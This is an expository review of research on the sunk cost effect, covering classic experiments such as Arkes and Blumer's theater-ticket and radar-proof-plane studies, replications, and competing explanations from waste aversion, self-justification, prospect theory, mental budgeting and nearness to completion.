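# Why people honor sunk costs: waste aversion, self-justification, loss framing and the pull of completion

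## What the sunk cost effect is and how it is measured

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has already spent and cannot recover. The sunk cost effect is a greater tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. For example, someone may sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, or stay in a terrible job because they trained for a year to get it. Companies and governments can behave in the same way. The usual example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, whose backers kept funding it after its costs had far exceeded their expectations. Psychologists and economists have studied the effect since the 1970s and still disagree about its causes.

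In standard economic theory, a choice should depend only on future costs and benefits. Suppose a person has already spent an amount s. Continuing would bring a benefit b at a further cost c, and stopping would bring no further cost or benefit. Continuing leaves the person with b − c − s, and stopping leaves them with −s. Because s is subtracted in both cases, continuing is better exactly when b is greater than c, however large s was.

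*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates the rule with a story adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy a $12 ticket. On the day of the game there is a blizzard. The winner would rather stay at home, but the friend insists on going because he paid $12. Yet the game and the snow are the same for both men, and the $12 is gone whether the friend goes or not.

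Past spending can still matter indirectly. A person who has practiced the violin for years probably enjoys playing it more than a beginner does, which is a good reason to keep playing. A person who has waited a long time for a bus may have good reason to think it will come soon. To exclude such cases, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, define the effect formally. In their definition, a person chooses between two options, X and Y, after sinking an amount r into X that does not change how good either option is. The person shows the sunk cost effect if they are more likely to choose X when r is above zero than when r is zero. They reserve the word "fallacy" for cases in which the person also wrongly believes that X is the better option.

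This definition is hard to test because an experiment must compare people who have incurred a sunk cost with people who have not, while keeping everything else about their options equal. Several of the best-known demonstrations do not meet this standard.

### Using a purchase and finishing a project

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of decision in which researchers have looked for the effect. A utilization decision is a choice about whether to use something already paid for, or which of two paid-for things to use. In the paper's example, a person with a theater ticket is invited to a dinner they would enjoy more, but goes to the play anyway. A progress decision is a choice about whether to spend more on an unfinished project or abandon it, as with Concorde.

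Someone who owns a theater ticket can see the show without paying more, whereas the manager of an unfinished project must spend more to get the full benefit, and quitting makes the loss of everything spent so far final. Progress decisions, which are about whether to continue such a project, also overlap with what management researchers call escalation of commitment, in which someone puts more resources into a course of action after bad news about it. Sunk costs are only one possible cause of escalation. An explanation that works well for theater tickets may therefore explain little about failing projects, and vice versa.

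### The classic experiments

Arkes and Blumer's most realistic experiment tested whether people who paid more for theater season tickets used more of them. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater in 1982 were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15, $2 less or $7 less. The researchers dropped six people who were buying as couples, because couples would decide together whether to go, leaving 54. Color-coded stubs showed how many tickets each group used. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for the $2 discount group and 3.29 for the $7 discount group. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, with no significant difference among them.

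The study's main strength is random assignment, since all three groups had the same plays to look forward to. The statistical evidence is weak for such a well-known result. In the overall analysis, attendance differed significantly only between the halves of the season, not between the price groups. The evidence for a sunk cost effect comes from planned comparisons within the first half, which used one-tailed tests (t = 1.79 and 1.83). Neither result would be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-tailed test. The $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as the $7 discount, which is odd if people attend because of how much they paid.

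The plane scenario, a progress decision, gave a much bigger difference. Students imagined that they were president of an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane that conventional radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a radar-proof plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish their plane. Another 60 students read about the same rival, but in their version the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggested spending the last $1 million of its research money on developing one. Only 10 of the 60 agreed.

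Arkes and Blumer tested whether people in the no-investment version said no because a $1 million plane sounded shoddy. They raised the sum to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes, so the low price was not the reason. The investment and no-investment groups still differed in how close the plane was to completion, which may itself affect people's answers.

Later researchers have most often borrowed a question about skiing. You have bought a $100 ticket for a weekend in Michigan and then a $50 ticket for a weekend in Wisconsin, which you expect to enjoy more. You then find that the trips are on the same weekend, and you can't sell or return either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose the Michigan trip, which cost more but which they expected to enjoy less.

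This experiment had no control group. Arkes and Blumer compared the answers with economic theory, which holds that everyone should choose Wisconsin, so they counted every choice of Michigan as evidence of a sunk cost effect, whatever the reason for it. They later ran something close to a control, in which students imagined that a radio station had offered them a free trip to either place. The students were told that they thought they would prefer Wisconsin, and that a travel agent valued the Michigan trip at $100 and the Wisconsin trip at $50. Of 86 students, 44 (51%) chose Michigan, compared with 54% in the earlier experiment, where participants imagined they had bought both tickets.

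Arkes and Blumer treated this as a test of whether having one's own money at stake strengthens the effect, and drew no firm conclusion. But if people choose the $100 Michigan trip just as often when it is free, the question may measure attraction to a high price rather than a sunk cost effect, perhaps because people take a high price as a sign of a better trip. Further data from Arkes and Blumer do not weaken this explanation. They put the original question to another 181 students to see whether economics courses reduce the effect (they did not), and only 61 chose Michigan. Across the two groups who had "paid", 39% chose the more expensive trip, a smaller share than among the students who had won it.

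Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, which repeated several studies by the marketing researcher Dilip Soman with 821 American adults. In one question, which resembled the ski trip, participants held tickets for a play and a rock concert on which they had spent unequal amounts, and they preferred the concert. The play was chosen by 48.2% of participants when it had cost more money, but by only 13.3% when it had cost more time. Sunk money may weigh more than sunk time in such choices, but a higher price may also suggest a better play, which more hours of work would not. This design cannot separate the two explanations.

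Another of their questions included a proper control. Participants imagined working on an invention for a competition and chose between a rocket engine and a solar-powered pump. Both needed the same resources to finish, and the previous year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine. When nothing had been spent, 10.9% chose the engine in the money version and 7.1% in the time version. When they had already invested in the engine, 31.0% chose it in the money version and 34.5% in the time version. The effect therefore appeared for both money and time, and it was no longer larger for money. It was also far smaller than in the plane scenario, and most people dropped the engine even after investing in it.

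### How large the effect is

Roth and colleagues pooled 100 effect sizes from studies published between 1976 and 2013 that varied the amount of money sunk. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. The average effect was 0.581 for utilization decisions (38 samples) and 0.443 for progress decisions (62 samples). Both are moderate effects, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

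In utilization decisions, the effect was weaker when more time had passed since the payment, which fits the finding that theater-goers' attendance evened out after the first half of the season. In progress decisions, however, the effect was stronger when more time separated the first investment from the later one. Roth and colleagues suggest that elapsed time may itself be an investment in a project. Knowledge of economics made no significant difference in either kind of decision.

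These averages combine results that varied much more from study to study than chance would produce. Roth and colleagues stress that the averages are also net effects, so they include the influence of anything else that differed between the groups in the original studies, such as how near a project was to completion. Most of the studies measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation.

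### Tests with real consequences

Field evidence on utilization decisions is mixed. Roth and colleagues describe a study at an all-you-can-eat pizza restaurant in which customers who paid full price ate more slices than those who paid half. They also describe a large experiment in Zambia, where the price households paid for a water purifier did not consistently affect how much they used it. They point out that a purifier lasts, so there is less pressure to use it up.

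Ronayne and colleagues ran a cleaner test online. Participants counted letters in blocks of Latin text, and 268 of them did well enough to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. They were then unexpectedly offered a free swap for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. There was little reason to refuse, but 23% kept the worse ticket. Some may have kept it simply because they owned it, which is known as the endowment effect. To check for this, the researchers gave the worse ticket to another 197 people who had done no work for it, and 7% of them kept it. The comparison is imperfect because the first group included only people who had succeeded at the task, but the gap of 16 percentage points suggests that real effort made some people more likely to keep an inferior option.

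For progress decisions, the result hardest to reconcile with the sunk cost effect comes from *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020), which used a laboratory task modeled on the familiar scenarios but with real payoffs. The experimenters varied the size of a project's initial investment and whether the participant was responsible for it. Participants then chose to terminate the project or pay more to finish it. The larger the initial investment, the less likely they were to continue, which is the reverse of the sunk cost effect. Responsibility for the initial investment made no difference, and participants with a stronger dislike of waste did not react more strongly to the sunk amount.

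The participants do not seem to have been unusual, since they showed the ordinary effect when they answered hypothetical scenarios. Even those who showed it strongly on paper did the opposite with money at stake. The revised paper, *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (2020, revised 2022), reports the same pattern. A person's answer about a failing airplane is evidently a poor guide to what that person does with an actual investment. These results do not establish that the effect is limited to hypothetical choices, however, because among the progress decisions in the meta-analysis, the few studies that did not rely on scenarios reported larger effects.

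Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, found a strong sunk cost effect in a progress task where the investment was mental effort. They ran it with 36 people in a laboratory and again with 89 online. Participants could accept or decline each "project" after seeing its difficulty and its chance of success, which was 40, 50 or 60%. If they accepted, they solved an arithmetic problem. Some projects ended there, but others turned out to need another problem, with a new difficulty and new odds, and participants chose again whether to continue. Success depended only on the stated odds, and participants expected a dollar for each success among five projects drawn at random.

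If participants had already solved a problem for a project, the odds that they would take on another for it were about four and a half times as high in the laboratory and about eight times as high online as if they had not. The amount of earlier effort mattered much less. A hard first problem made people more willing to continue than an easier one did, but only when the next problem was also hard.

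Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that effort and time are not fully separate, because anyone on a second problem has also spent more time on the project. Participants also faced a second choice only if they accepted the first problem, so the second choices come disproportionately from people, and from moments, inclined to say yes. Someone who always declines hard problems never reaches the condition with a hard first problem, and those who do reach it may accept hard problems readily regardless of what they have just done. The statistical model allowed for each person's general willingness to accept, but not for a particular tolerance of hard problems. Some of the very large gap between no effort and some effort is probably a sunk cost effect, but the finding about more versus less effort is less certain.

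### What an explanation must account for

The sunk cost effect may not be a single tendency. In *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, Białek and Biesiada (2025) gave 395 people sets of sunk cost scenarios, including the ski trip and the plane, and found that a person's answer to one scenario barely predicted their answer to the next. Internal consistency ranged from 0.14 to 0.57, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. The first set is a doubtful test because it seems to include a version of the plane story in which the company has spent nothing, but the second set was even less consistent. Ronayne and colleagues found one common factor behind eight scenarios, though they had picked those eight from eighteen for the purpose.

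A satisfactory explanation has to cover both people who use a ticket because they paid for it and people who spend more money to finish a project, or be presented as an explanation of only one. It also has to explain why time has opposite effects, why effort and hours matter as well as money, and why the amount spent has a weak and irregular effect. At the theater, a $2 discount had as much effect as a $7 one, and in the investment task a larger sum made people more likely to quit. Perhaps the hardest thing to explain is why someone would finish the doomed airplane on a questionnaire but, with real money in the project, quit sooner the more of it has been spent.

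## Avoiding waste and justifying past decisions

In late 1981 the US Congress was preparing to review funding for construction of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. Arkes and Blumer quote two senators who wanted to continue the project. One said that stopping after an investment of $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". The other called stopping "a serious waste of funds already invested".

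Both senators saw stopping as a kind of admission, and two of the main explanations of the sunk cost effect start from the same idea. One is that people continue because they don't want to waste resources or look wasteful. The other, self-justification, is that stopping would mean admitting their own earlier decision was wrong.

Waste aversion and self-justification are easy to confuse. *The feeling of throwing good money after bad* gives the example of a diner who is full but keeps eating the last course of a set dinner, both to justify the money already spent and to avoid wasting it. But the two explanations differ over whose spending should matter, because a stranger's money can be wasted as easily as one's own, while nobody needs to justify a stranger's decision.

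### A useful rule applied too widely

The psychologist Hal Arkes, who coauthored the theater study, traces the sunk cost effect to a rule against waste that most people learn as children. It is usually a good rule. Someone who finishes one carton of milk before opening the next spends less on milk. Using a theater ticket saves no money, but an unused ticket looks like waste, so people apply the rule anyway. If he is right, children too young to have learned the rule should show a weaker effect.

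Arkes and Blumer tested for the rule against waste with a question about TV dinners. You buy one on sale for $3, then invite a friend over and have to pay the full $5 for a second, identical dinner. When both are cooked, the friend calls to say he is ill. You can eat only one dinner and can't freeze the other. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and two would eat the $3 one. Arkes and Blumer excluded those two, leaving 21 of 87 (24%) who preferred the more expensive dinner, presumably because throwing it away seemed more wasteful.

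A split of 21 to two is very unlikely to be chance. It is also hard to explain by self-justification, since nobody in the story has made a bad decision. But the dinners are identical, so eating the more expensive one requires no sacrifice. The answers show that some people use past spending to break a tie, though three quarters of the students had no preference. They do not show that anyone would give up a better dinner to avoid waste.

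The same dislike of waste can stop people from spending. In another of Arkes and Blumer's questions, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either new delivery trucks or a new printing press. A week later a bankrupt competitor offers a computerized press for $10,000. It is 50% faster than the owner's current press, whether old or new, and costs half as much to run. The owner can't sell the current press. Among students told the owner had bought trucks, 49 of 64 (77%) would take the offer, compared with only 43 of 81 (53%) among those told the owner had bought a press. Several who refused wrote that they already had a good, expensive new press. A second version, which equalized the absolute speed of the machines, gave the same result.

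People keep the $200,000 press because of what it cost, so this is still a sunk cost effect. It shows that people can honor sunk costs without spending more on a bad investment. But it doesn't favor waste aversion over self-justification as an explanation, because replacing a week-old press would both waste it and suggest that buying it had been a mistake.

### Testing the waste explanation

Arkes returned to the subject in 1996 with three small studies. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated all three with 659 Americans, doubling the prices to allow for inflation. Their paper was a registered report, so reviewers approved the methods before data collection. Two of the three results replicated, both with weaker effects than in the original.

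One of the two concerned a pair of moviegoers. Mr. Munn can go only on Mondays, when the theater offers three tickets for $12 instead of the usual $5 each. He wants to see only two films, so he buys two single tickets. Mr. Fry can go only on Fridays, when there is no offer, and he also buys two single tickets. Then the theater adds a third film that interests both men. Of Arkes's 48 participants, 34 thought Mr. Munn would be less likely to buy another $5 ticket, since he would then have spent $15 on three tickets he could have bought for $12. In the replication, 37% thought Mr. Fry was more likely to go, 8% thought Mr. Munn was, and 55% saw no difference.

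The result replicated, but it may have little to do with waste. When Zhu and Feldman asked participants to rate four possible reasons for their answers, they rated consistency with past behavior highest and minimizing waste lowest. Many may have assumed that Mr. Munn had decided two films a month were enough.

In the study that failed to replicate, people were asked whether they would replace an outdated tax program. The new one cost $50 in both versions of the question, but in one version that was the price after a $30 rebate for handing in the old program. In 1996, 11 of 29 people chose to buy it with the rebate and three of 26 without. In the replication, the figures were 65% and 61%, and the rebate did not significantly affect how wasteful people thought the purchase was.

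The third study bears most directly on sunk costs. Arkes's 55 participants imagined that their company had spent $40,000 developing a plastic cloth for camping tents. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a tent that was cheaper, lighter and more durable. Participants could spend the last of their research funds to finish, or they could quit and sell the cloth for $5,000. In one version the $5,000 was its scrap value. In the other, a roofer would pay the same sum and sew the pieces into a tarp, to keep rain off houses while he replaced their shingles. With scrap as the alternative, 23 of 26 people (88%) continued. With the roofer, 19 of 29 (66%) did. (Zhu and Feldman print the second figure as 19 of 26, but the percentage and the total of 55 imply 29.)

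This design is better than the plane scenario because both groups have spent the same amount and are equally close to finishing, and they differ only in what happens to the cloth. A supporter of the self-justification explanation could still reply that a useful tarp makes the original investment look less foolish.

In the replication, 228 of 328 people (70%) continued when the cloth would go for scrap, compared with 198 of 331 (60%) when the roofer would use it. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size w, which measures how strongly two categories are related, fell from 0.23 in the original study to 0.09. Among the 225 people who saw the tent question before the other two, the difference was not significant, although Zhu and Feldman warn that this subgroup is too small to support strong conclusions.

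Sixty percent of people finished an inferior tent even though a roofer had a good use for the cloth. This is weak evidence against waste aversion as the main cause, because the roofer barely changed how wasteful quitting seemed. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the wastefulness of quitting at 4.33 when the cloth went for scrap and 4.06 when it went to the roofer. This difference of about a quarter of a point accompanied a ten-percentage-point change in choices. The result doesn't show what people would do if quitting seemed to involve no waste.

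Participants' own explanations don't settle the matter either. They rated minimizing waste about as highly as getting value for money, and well above avoiding negative emotions. But they rated it almost equally in both versions, and someone who abandons the tent can also claim to be minimizing waste by saving the remaining research funds.

If people follow a rule against waste, those who care more about rules might show a stronger sunk cost effect. *Neural mechanisms and personality correlates of the sunk cost effect*, a brain-imaging study, reports that people high in agreeableness and conscientiousness were more susceptible, and that activity in the insula, a brain region, strongly mediated this relationship. But conscientious people may also dislike leaving things unfinished, which would produce the same correlation. In Negrini and colleagues' investment task, people who disliked waste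 more were no more sensitive to sunk money.

### Justifying one's own decision

The idea of self-justification grew out of cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict, and they reduce it by changing one of the beliefs or adding others that reconcile them. Suppose a manager believes that she makes sensible decisions and then learns that a project she chose is losing money. She could admit the mistake, which would lower her opinion of herself, or she could conclude that the project is sound but needs more money. Investing more fits that conclusion, and if the project recovers, it will prove that she was right.

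If this reasoning is right, people should be most generous to a failing project that they chose themselves. They have no decision to defend if someone else chose the project, and no need to justify their own choice if it is doing well.

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) tested the prediction with business students. They read about a company with falling income whose directors wanted to spend an extra $10 million developing either its consumer or its industrial products. Some students made the choice themselves, while others learned that someone else had made it. All of them then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen products had become profitable while the others kept losing money, or the reverse. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two product lines.

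In one experiment, students gave far more money to a failing program if they had chosen it themselves. Students who had chosen a program also gave it more money when it had failed than when it had succeeded. Research on escalation of commitment grew out of this experiment.

Later attempts to reproduce Staw's result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than in the original, and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever products were doing better. Of the earlier attempts they list, one found the effect in simulated managerial decisions, another did not find it in a marketing setting, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating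 Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result.

In the original experiment, Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish experiment because it was not part of the hypothesis and because writing might improve people's memory of the information. But someone who has just written a defense of a decision probably feels more bound to it. The omission could explain some of the difference in results, and if it does, responsibility alone has less influence than the original experiment suggests.

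Arkes and Blumer had a more basic objection to dissonance theory. The theory explains why people who have suffered for something come to value it more, but investors in a failing project seldom grow fond of it. The theory also doesn't explain why, in the story of the football game and the blizzard, the man who bought his ticket is more eager to go than the man who won his. The buyer goes because he expects to feel bad if he stays home. Arkes and Blumer argue that waste aversion explains this feeling as regret at having wasted the price of the ticket, while dissonance theory doesn't explain what would cause it.

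A dissonance theorist could answer that staying home leaves the buyer with two conflicting thoughts, that he is careful with money and that he paid $12 for nothing. This explanation works well enough if he was foolish to buy the ticket. But he couldn't have known about the blizzard, so wasting the ticket doesn't show poor judgment. If the theorist argues that paying for nothing hurts even when nobody is to blame, that is the same explanation as waste aversion.

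### Whether optimism is a cause or an excuse

People who have invested in a project also tend to rate its chances higher. When Arkes and Blumer asked students how likely the radar-proof plane was to succeed financially, the 76 whose company had already invested gave an average of 41%, and the 82 who were considering a new project gave 34%. The difference is small but statistically significant. Past spending may make people optimistic, which may then lead them to continue. Or people may decide to continue for some other reason and then raise their estimate so that the decision looks sensible.

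In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel (2000) tried to distinguish between these interpretations. In their first experiment, 148 students answered versions of the plane question. Half of them also read that the marketing department, which had been very accurate in the past, put the chance of success at 34%. In that half, estimates of success were nearly the same, at 37% with a sunk cost and 35% without. If people continued because they were optimistic, the sunk cost effect should have nearly disappeared.

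Seeing the 34% figure hardly changed the effect of past spending on students' choices. Among those who saw it, 26 of 37 would invest when the company had already spent money on the plane, compared with 11 of 38 when it had not, a gap of 41 percentage points. Among those who saw no figure, the numbers were 24 of 37 and 7 of 36, a gap of 45 points. People therefore do not need inflated hopes to continue.

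In the second experiment, students imagined that they had spent either 10% or 90% of the research money, and they estimated the plane's chances of success either before or after deciding whether to continue. Those who decided first gave higher estimates. This suggests that much of the optimism serves to justify a decision already made, as dissonance theory would predict. Arkes had given the theory little weight in 1985, but he and Hutzel cite it here as one explanation for the higher estimates.

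Optimism may matter more when people are responsible for starting a project. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that participants who had chosen a course of action themselves evaluated information about it with a bias toward reinvesting, and that this bias statistically accounted for part of the effect of responsibility. The analysis can't prove that the bias came before the decision to reinvest, but it is consistent with people talking themselves into continuing in tasks like Staw's, even if they don't need to in the plane scenario.

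### When someone else made the investment

If self-justification were the main cause of the sunk cost effect, the effect should mostly disappear when people judge someone else's investment. Arkes and Blumer rewrote the plane scenario in the third person, so that students advised a company called Acme Airlines instead of imagining themselves as its president. Of 58 students, 37 (64%) said Acme should finish the plane. In another group of 37 students, only two (5%) said it should start one.

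When students imagined being the president, 85% would finish the plane, while 64% would have Acme finish one. Arkes and Blumer took this difference as a sign that personal involvement strengthens the sunk cost effect. But students were also less willing to have Acme start a plane (5%) than to start one as president (17%). The effect is the gap between finishing and starting, and that gap shrank only from 69 to 58 percentage points. It did not shrink when measured in odds, since the odds of saying yes were about 30 times as high with a sunk cost as without one in both versions. The plane being nearly finished may account for part of this gap, but personal responsibility seems to account for very little.

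*The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) tested the same idea in eight experiments with 6,076 people. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes one of the scenarios. You are at a potluck and have taken a slice of a cake worth $50, but it is so rich that you are full after a couple of bites. Either you or a friend bought the cake, on sale for $15 nearby or for $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away. People were more likely to finish the slice if the cake had cost more, even when the friend had paid. The cake is the same in each case, so the higher price is not much of a clue to its quality, whereas in the ski-trip question it may be.

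Politeness does not seem to explain why people eat the cake. Olivola found that it made no clear difference whether the buyer was a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger, or whether the buyer would see what the participant did. Waste aversion can easily explain these results, since the $60 would be wasted no matter who had spent it.

Self-justification could still explain why people honor someone else's sunk costs if they can take on that person's need to justify the decision. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, examined this possibility in three experiments that created a psychological connection between a first decision maker and a second. This matters to companies because a common remedy for escalation is to hand the next decision to a new person. A felt connection may well matter in a company, but it is less helpful in explaining why people finish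 a stranger's cake.

In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation, but escalation also occurred without them. Self-justification probably adds to the sunk cost effect in some settings without being its usual source.

### When nothing goes to waste

Waste aversion is likewise a weaker explanation if people still honor sunk costs when nothing is lost by stopping. Mattei and Michael ran four preregistered experiments with 1,481 people, using scenarios in which the earlier investment could serve a new goal if the project ended. Another person's effort still made participants more likely to continue, and in one experiment it had more influence than their own. The effect did not detectably differ between cases where the other person had made the first decision alone and cases where the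 participant had shared in it, which is hard to explain by self-justification too.

*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports similar results from a task in which people actually did the work. Participants persisted more after putting in effort themselves, even though none of it would go to waste. In a second experiment, they persisted more after a partner had put in effort. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their choices.

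These experiments would be stronger evidence against waste aversion if we knew that participants saw no waste in them. But in the tent replication, participants rated abandoning the project as quite wasteful even when the roofer had a good use for the cloth. People may feel that their effort is wasted when it doesn't serve its original purpose, even if it could serve another.

Mattei (2025), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, proposes that people persist mainly to protect their reputations and relationships, and reports that escalation fades when there is no audience or obligation. This would explain why a partner's effort can count for more than one's own. The proposal fits less well with Olivola's finding that people honor a cost whether or not the person who paid it is watching, or with the TV-dinner question, where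 the friend has already canceled and nobody else will know which dinner was thrown away.

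## Loss framing and nearness to completion

Waste aversion and self-justification are both reasons to feel bad about stopping. Another explanation, which depends on neither, concerns how people add up losses. It comes from prospect theory, a description of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they had before they bought a ticket. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size (loss aversion). People also show diminishing sensitivity, so each additional dollar matters less the further they are from the reference point. Losing $10 hurts more than having a $100 loss grow to $110.

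### The drive through the snowstorm

In 1980 Richard Thaler used prospect theory to explain why having paid for a ticket might lead someone to drive through a snowstorm to a game. In an essay for the business school Chicago Booth, he traces the example to a time when he and a friend got free tickets to a basketball game in Buffalo, normally a 75-minute drive away. They stayed home because of a snowstorm, and the friend said they would have gone if they had paid full price.

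Suppose losing an amount x has a value of −λ√x, where λ (lambda) sets how heavily losses weigh. The square root produces diminishing sensitivity, so a loss four times as large feels only twice as bad. The ticket costs 16, the drive through the storm is as unpleasant as losing 9, and the pleasure of the game is worth 3λ.

| | Free ticket | Paid ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the game | 3λ − λ√9 = 0 | 3λ − λ√(16 + 9) = −2λ |
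| Stay home | 0 | −λ√16 = −4λ |

The storm alone is a loss of 3λ. For a ticket buyer already down 16, it adds only λ, because the loss grows from 4λ to 5λ. The buyer will therefore go to any game worth more than λ, but someone with a free ticket will go only if the game is worth more than 3λ. If the game is worth exactly 3λ, the person with the free ticket is indifferent, while the buyer goes.

The sunk cost effect in this example comes from diminishing sensitivity rather than loss aversion, a common explanation for it. Valuing a loss of x at −λx removes diminishing sensitivity but keeps loss aversion. The storm then has a value of −9λ, so the game must be worth 9λ to leave the person with the free ticket indifferent. The buyer gets 9λ − 25λ = −16λ by going and −16λ by staying home, so the buyer is also indifferent, however large λ is.

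The explanation also assumes that people count the ticket price and the storm in one mental account, Thaler's term for a group of costs and benefits that people tally together, as if in a ledger. If the buyer felt the two losses separately, going would be worth 3λ − 4λ − 3λ = −4λ, the same as staying home. But the explanation also requires people to leave the pleasure of the game out of that account. If the pleasure canceled the unpleasantness of the storm, the buyer would be down 16 whether they went or stayed home. It is not obvious why people would combine the ticket price with the storm but keep the game separate.

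Thaler's later work on mental accounting gives a simpler version. As Roth and colleagues describe it, a purchase opens a mental account that stays open until the buyer gets the benefit, and a buyer who misses the game closes the account "in the red". Past payments may also affect decisions less over time, which John Gourville and Dilip Soman call payment depreciation. That would explain why the price of a theater ticket stopped affecting attendance in the second half of the season.

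The square-root formula fits the size of the discounts less well. It implies that a $2 discount on a $15 ticket should weaken the effect only about a fifth as much as a $7 discount, but at the theater both discounts reduced attendance by about the same amount. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence against the formula.

### Gambling to recover a loss

Unlike using a ticket, continuing a failing project might win back the money already spent. Suppose a company has spent 16 on a project and needs another 9 to finish it. If the project succeeds, it will bring in 25 and the company will break even. If it fails, the company will have lost 25.

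Under the same square-root formula, quitting is worth −4λ. Continuing is worth 0 if the project succeeds and −5λ if it fails, so continuing is better whenever the chance of success is above 20%. But paying 9 for a chance at 25 makes financial sense only if that chance is above 36%. Between 20% and 36%, a manager who values losses this way will continue even though the expected return is less than the 9 it costs.

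Loss aversion can also create a gap between people with and without a sunk cost by making those without one too cautious. If losses count twice as much as gains and there is no diminishing sensitivity, a newcomer who has spent nothing will want at least a 53% chance of success before paying the same 9 for a possible 25. Under the same assumptions, the manager who is already down 16 will continue at anything above 36%, which is the right threshold.

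Arkes and Blumer add that people give extra weight to losses that are certain. Stopping a project makes the loss certain, whereas continuing leaves some hope of avoiding it. They also cite a 1956 finding that long shots at a racetrack are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors are behind. That fits the theory, although the people who stay for the last race may be keener gamblers.

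In 1986 the management researcher Glen Whyte argued that this kind of framing explains escalation of commitment without self-justification. A manager who sees the choice as one between a sure loss and a gamble on recovery will tend to gamble, even if someone else started the project. In *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, Morgan and Hansen (2006) compared prospect theory with self-justification theory after removing differences in framing between their experimental conditions. They found that prospect theory predicted escalation better in the setting they tested.

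Loss framing alone doesn't explain why responsibility would matter, as it did in Staw's experiment, where both groups of students saw the same losses. Whyte could reply that people feel a loss is more their own when they caused it, but that brings back much of the self-justification account. This problem is smaller for Whyte than it once seemed, because Staw's result has not replicated reliably.

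A more serious weakness is that prospect theory doesn't specify the reference point. A manager who has accepted that the 16 is gone will measure gains and losses from the present, and then past spending has no influence. The theory also doesn't explain why a sure loss is so unpleasant. Arkes and Blumer suggest this is because stopping means admitting that the money was wasted. If they are right, prospect theory describes how people feel about losses, and waste aversion partly explains why they feel that way.

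### Stopping too early

Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, found that people sometimes wrongly stopped investing because of what they had already spent. If past losses make people gamble, larger losses should generally have the opposite effect and make them more willing to continue. One of Heath's studies was a laboratory experiment with real money at stake.

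Heath's explanation is that people set a mental budget for a kind of expense and track their spending against it. For a project, the budget tends to be the return they expect. Suppose someone expects a project to return 10, has spent 9 and needs another 3 to finish. Finishing is worthwhile because it brings in 10 for 3. But total spending would reach 12, over the budget of 10, so the person quits. This is also a sunk-cost mistake, since someone who had spent nothing would gladly pay 3 for 10.

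Mental budgeting and loss framing both rely on mental accounts, but they predict opposite behavior from the same past spending. Which prediction holds may depend on whether people know the expected payoff. Ting (2009), in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, reports that in one of Heath's experiments, higher sunk costs led to more escalation only when participants had no information about the expected payoff. Without that information, people have no obvious budget to exceed, and they may assume that a bigger investment will bring a bigger return.

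This could explain why Negrini and colleagues found that people with real money in a project quit sooner the more they had spent. Their participants faced actual payoffs, while the usual scenarios are vague about what finishing would earn. Heath also expected escalation when spending is hard to track, as it often is with time and effort. Bogdanov and colleagues found a strong effect of mental effort, which is consistent with this. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from comparing them whether budgeting made the difference.

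### The pull of the finish

All of these explanations concern what a person has already spent. But spending usually moves a project forward, so an experiment that varies spending often varies progress too. In 1990 the management researcher Howard Garland found that people's willingness to put more money into a project rose in a straight line with the share of its budget already spent. This could reflect nearness to completion as well as sunk costs, because a project that has used 90% of its budget also sounds 90% finished. *The critical point*, a paper on ending projects from the Project Management Institute, notes that spending on a typical project rises as the project advances, usually along an S-shaped curve.

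In 1993, Donald Conlon and Garland ran two experiments about a research and development project, varying how much money the company had spent independently of how close the project was to completion. Closeness to completion had a much stronger influence than money spent on whether people wanted to continue.

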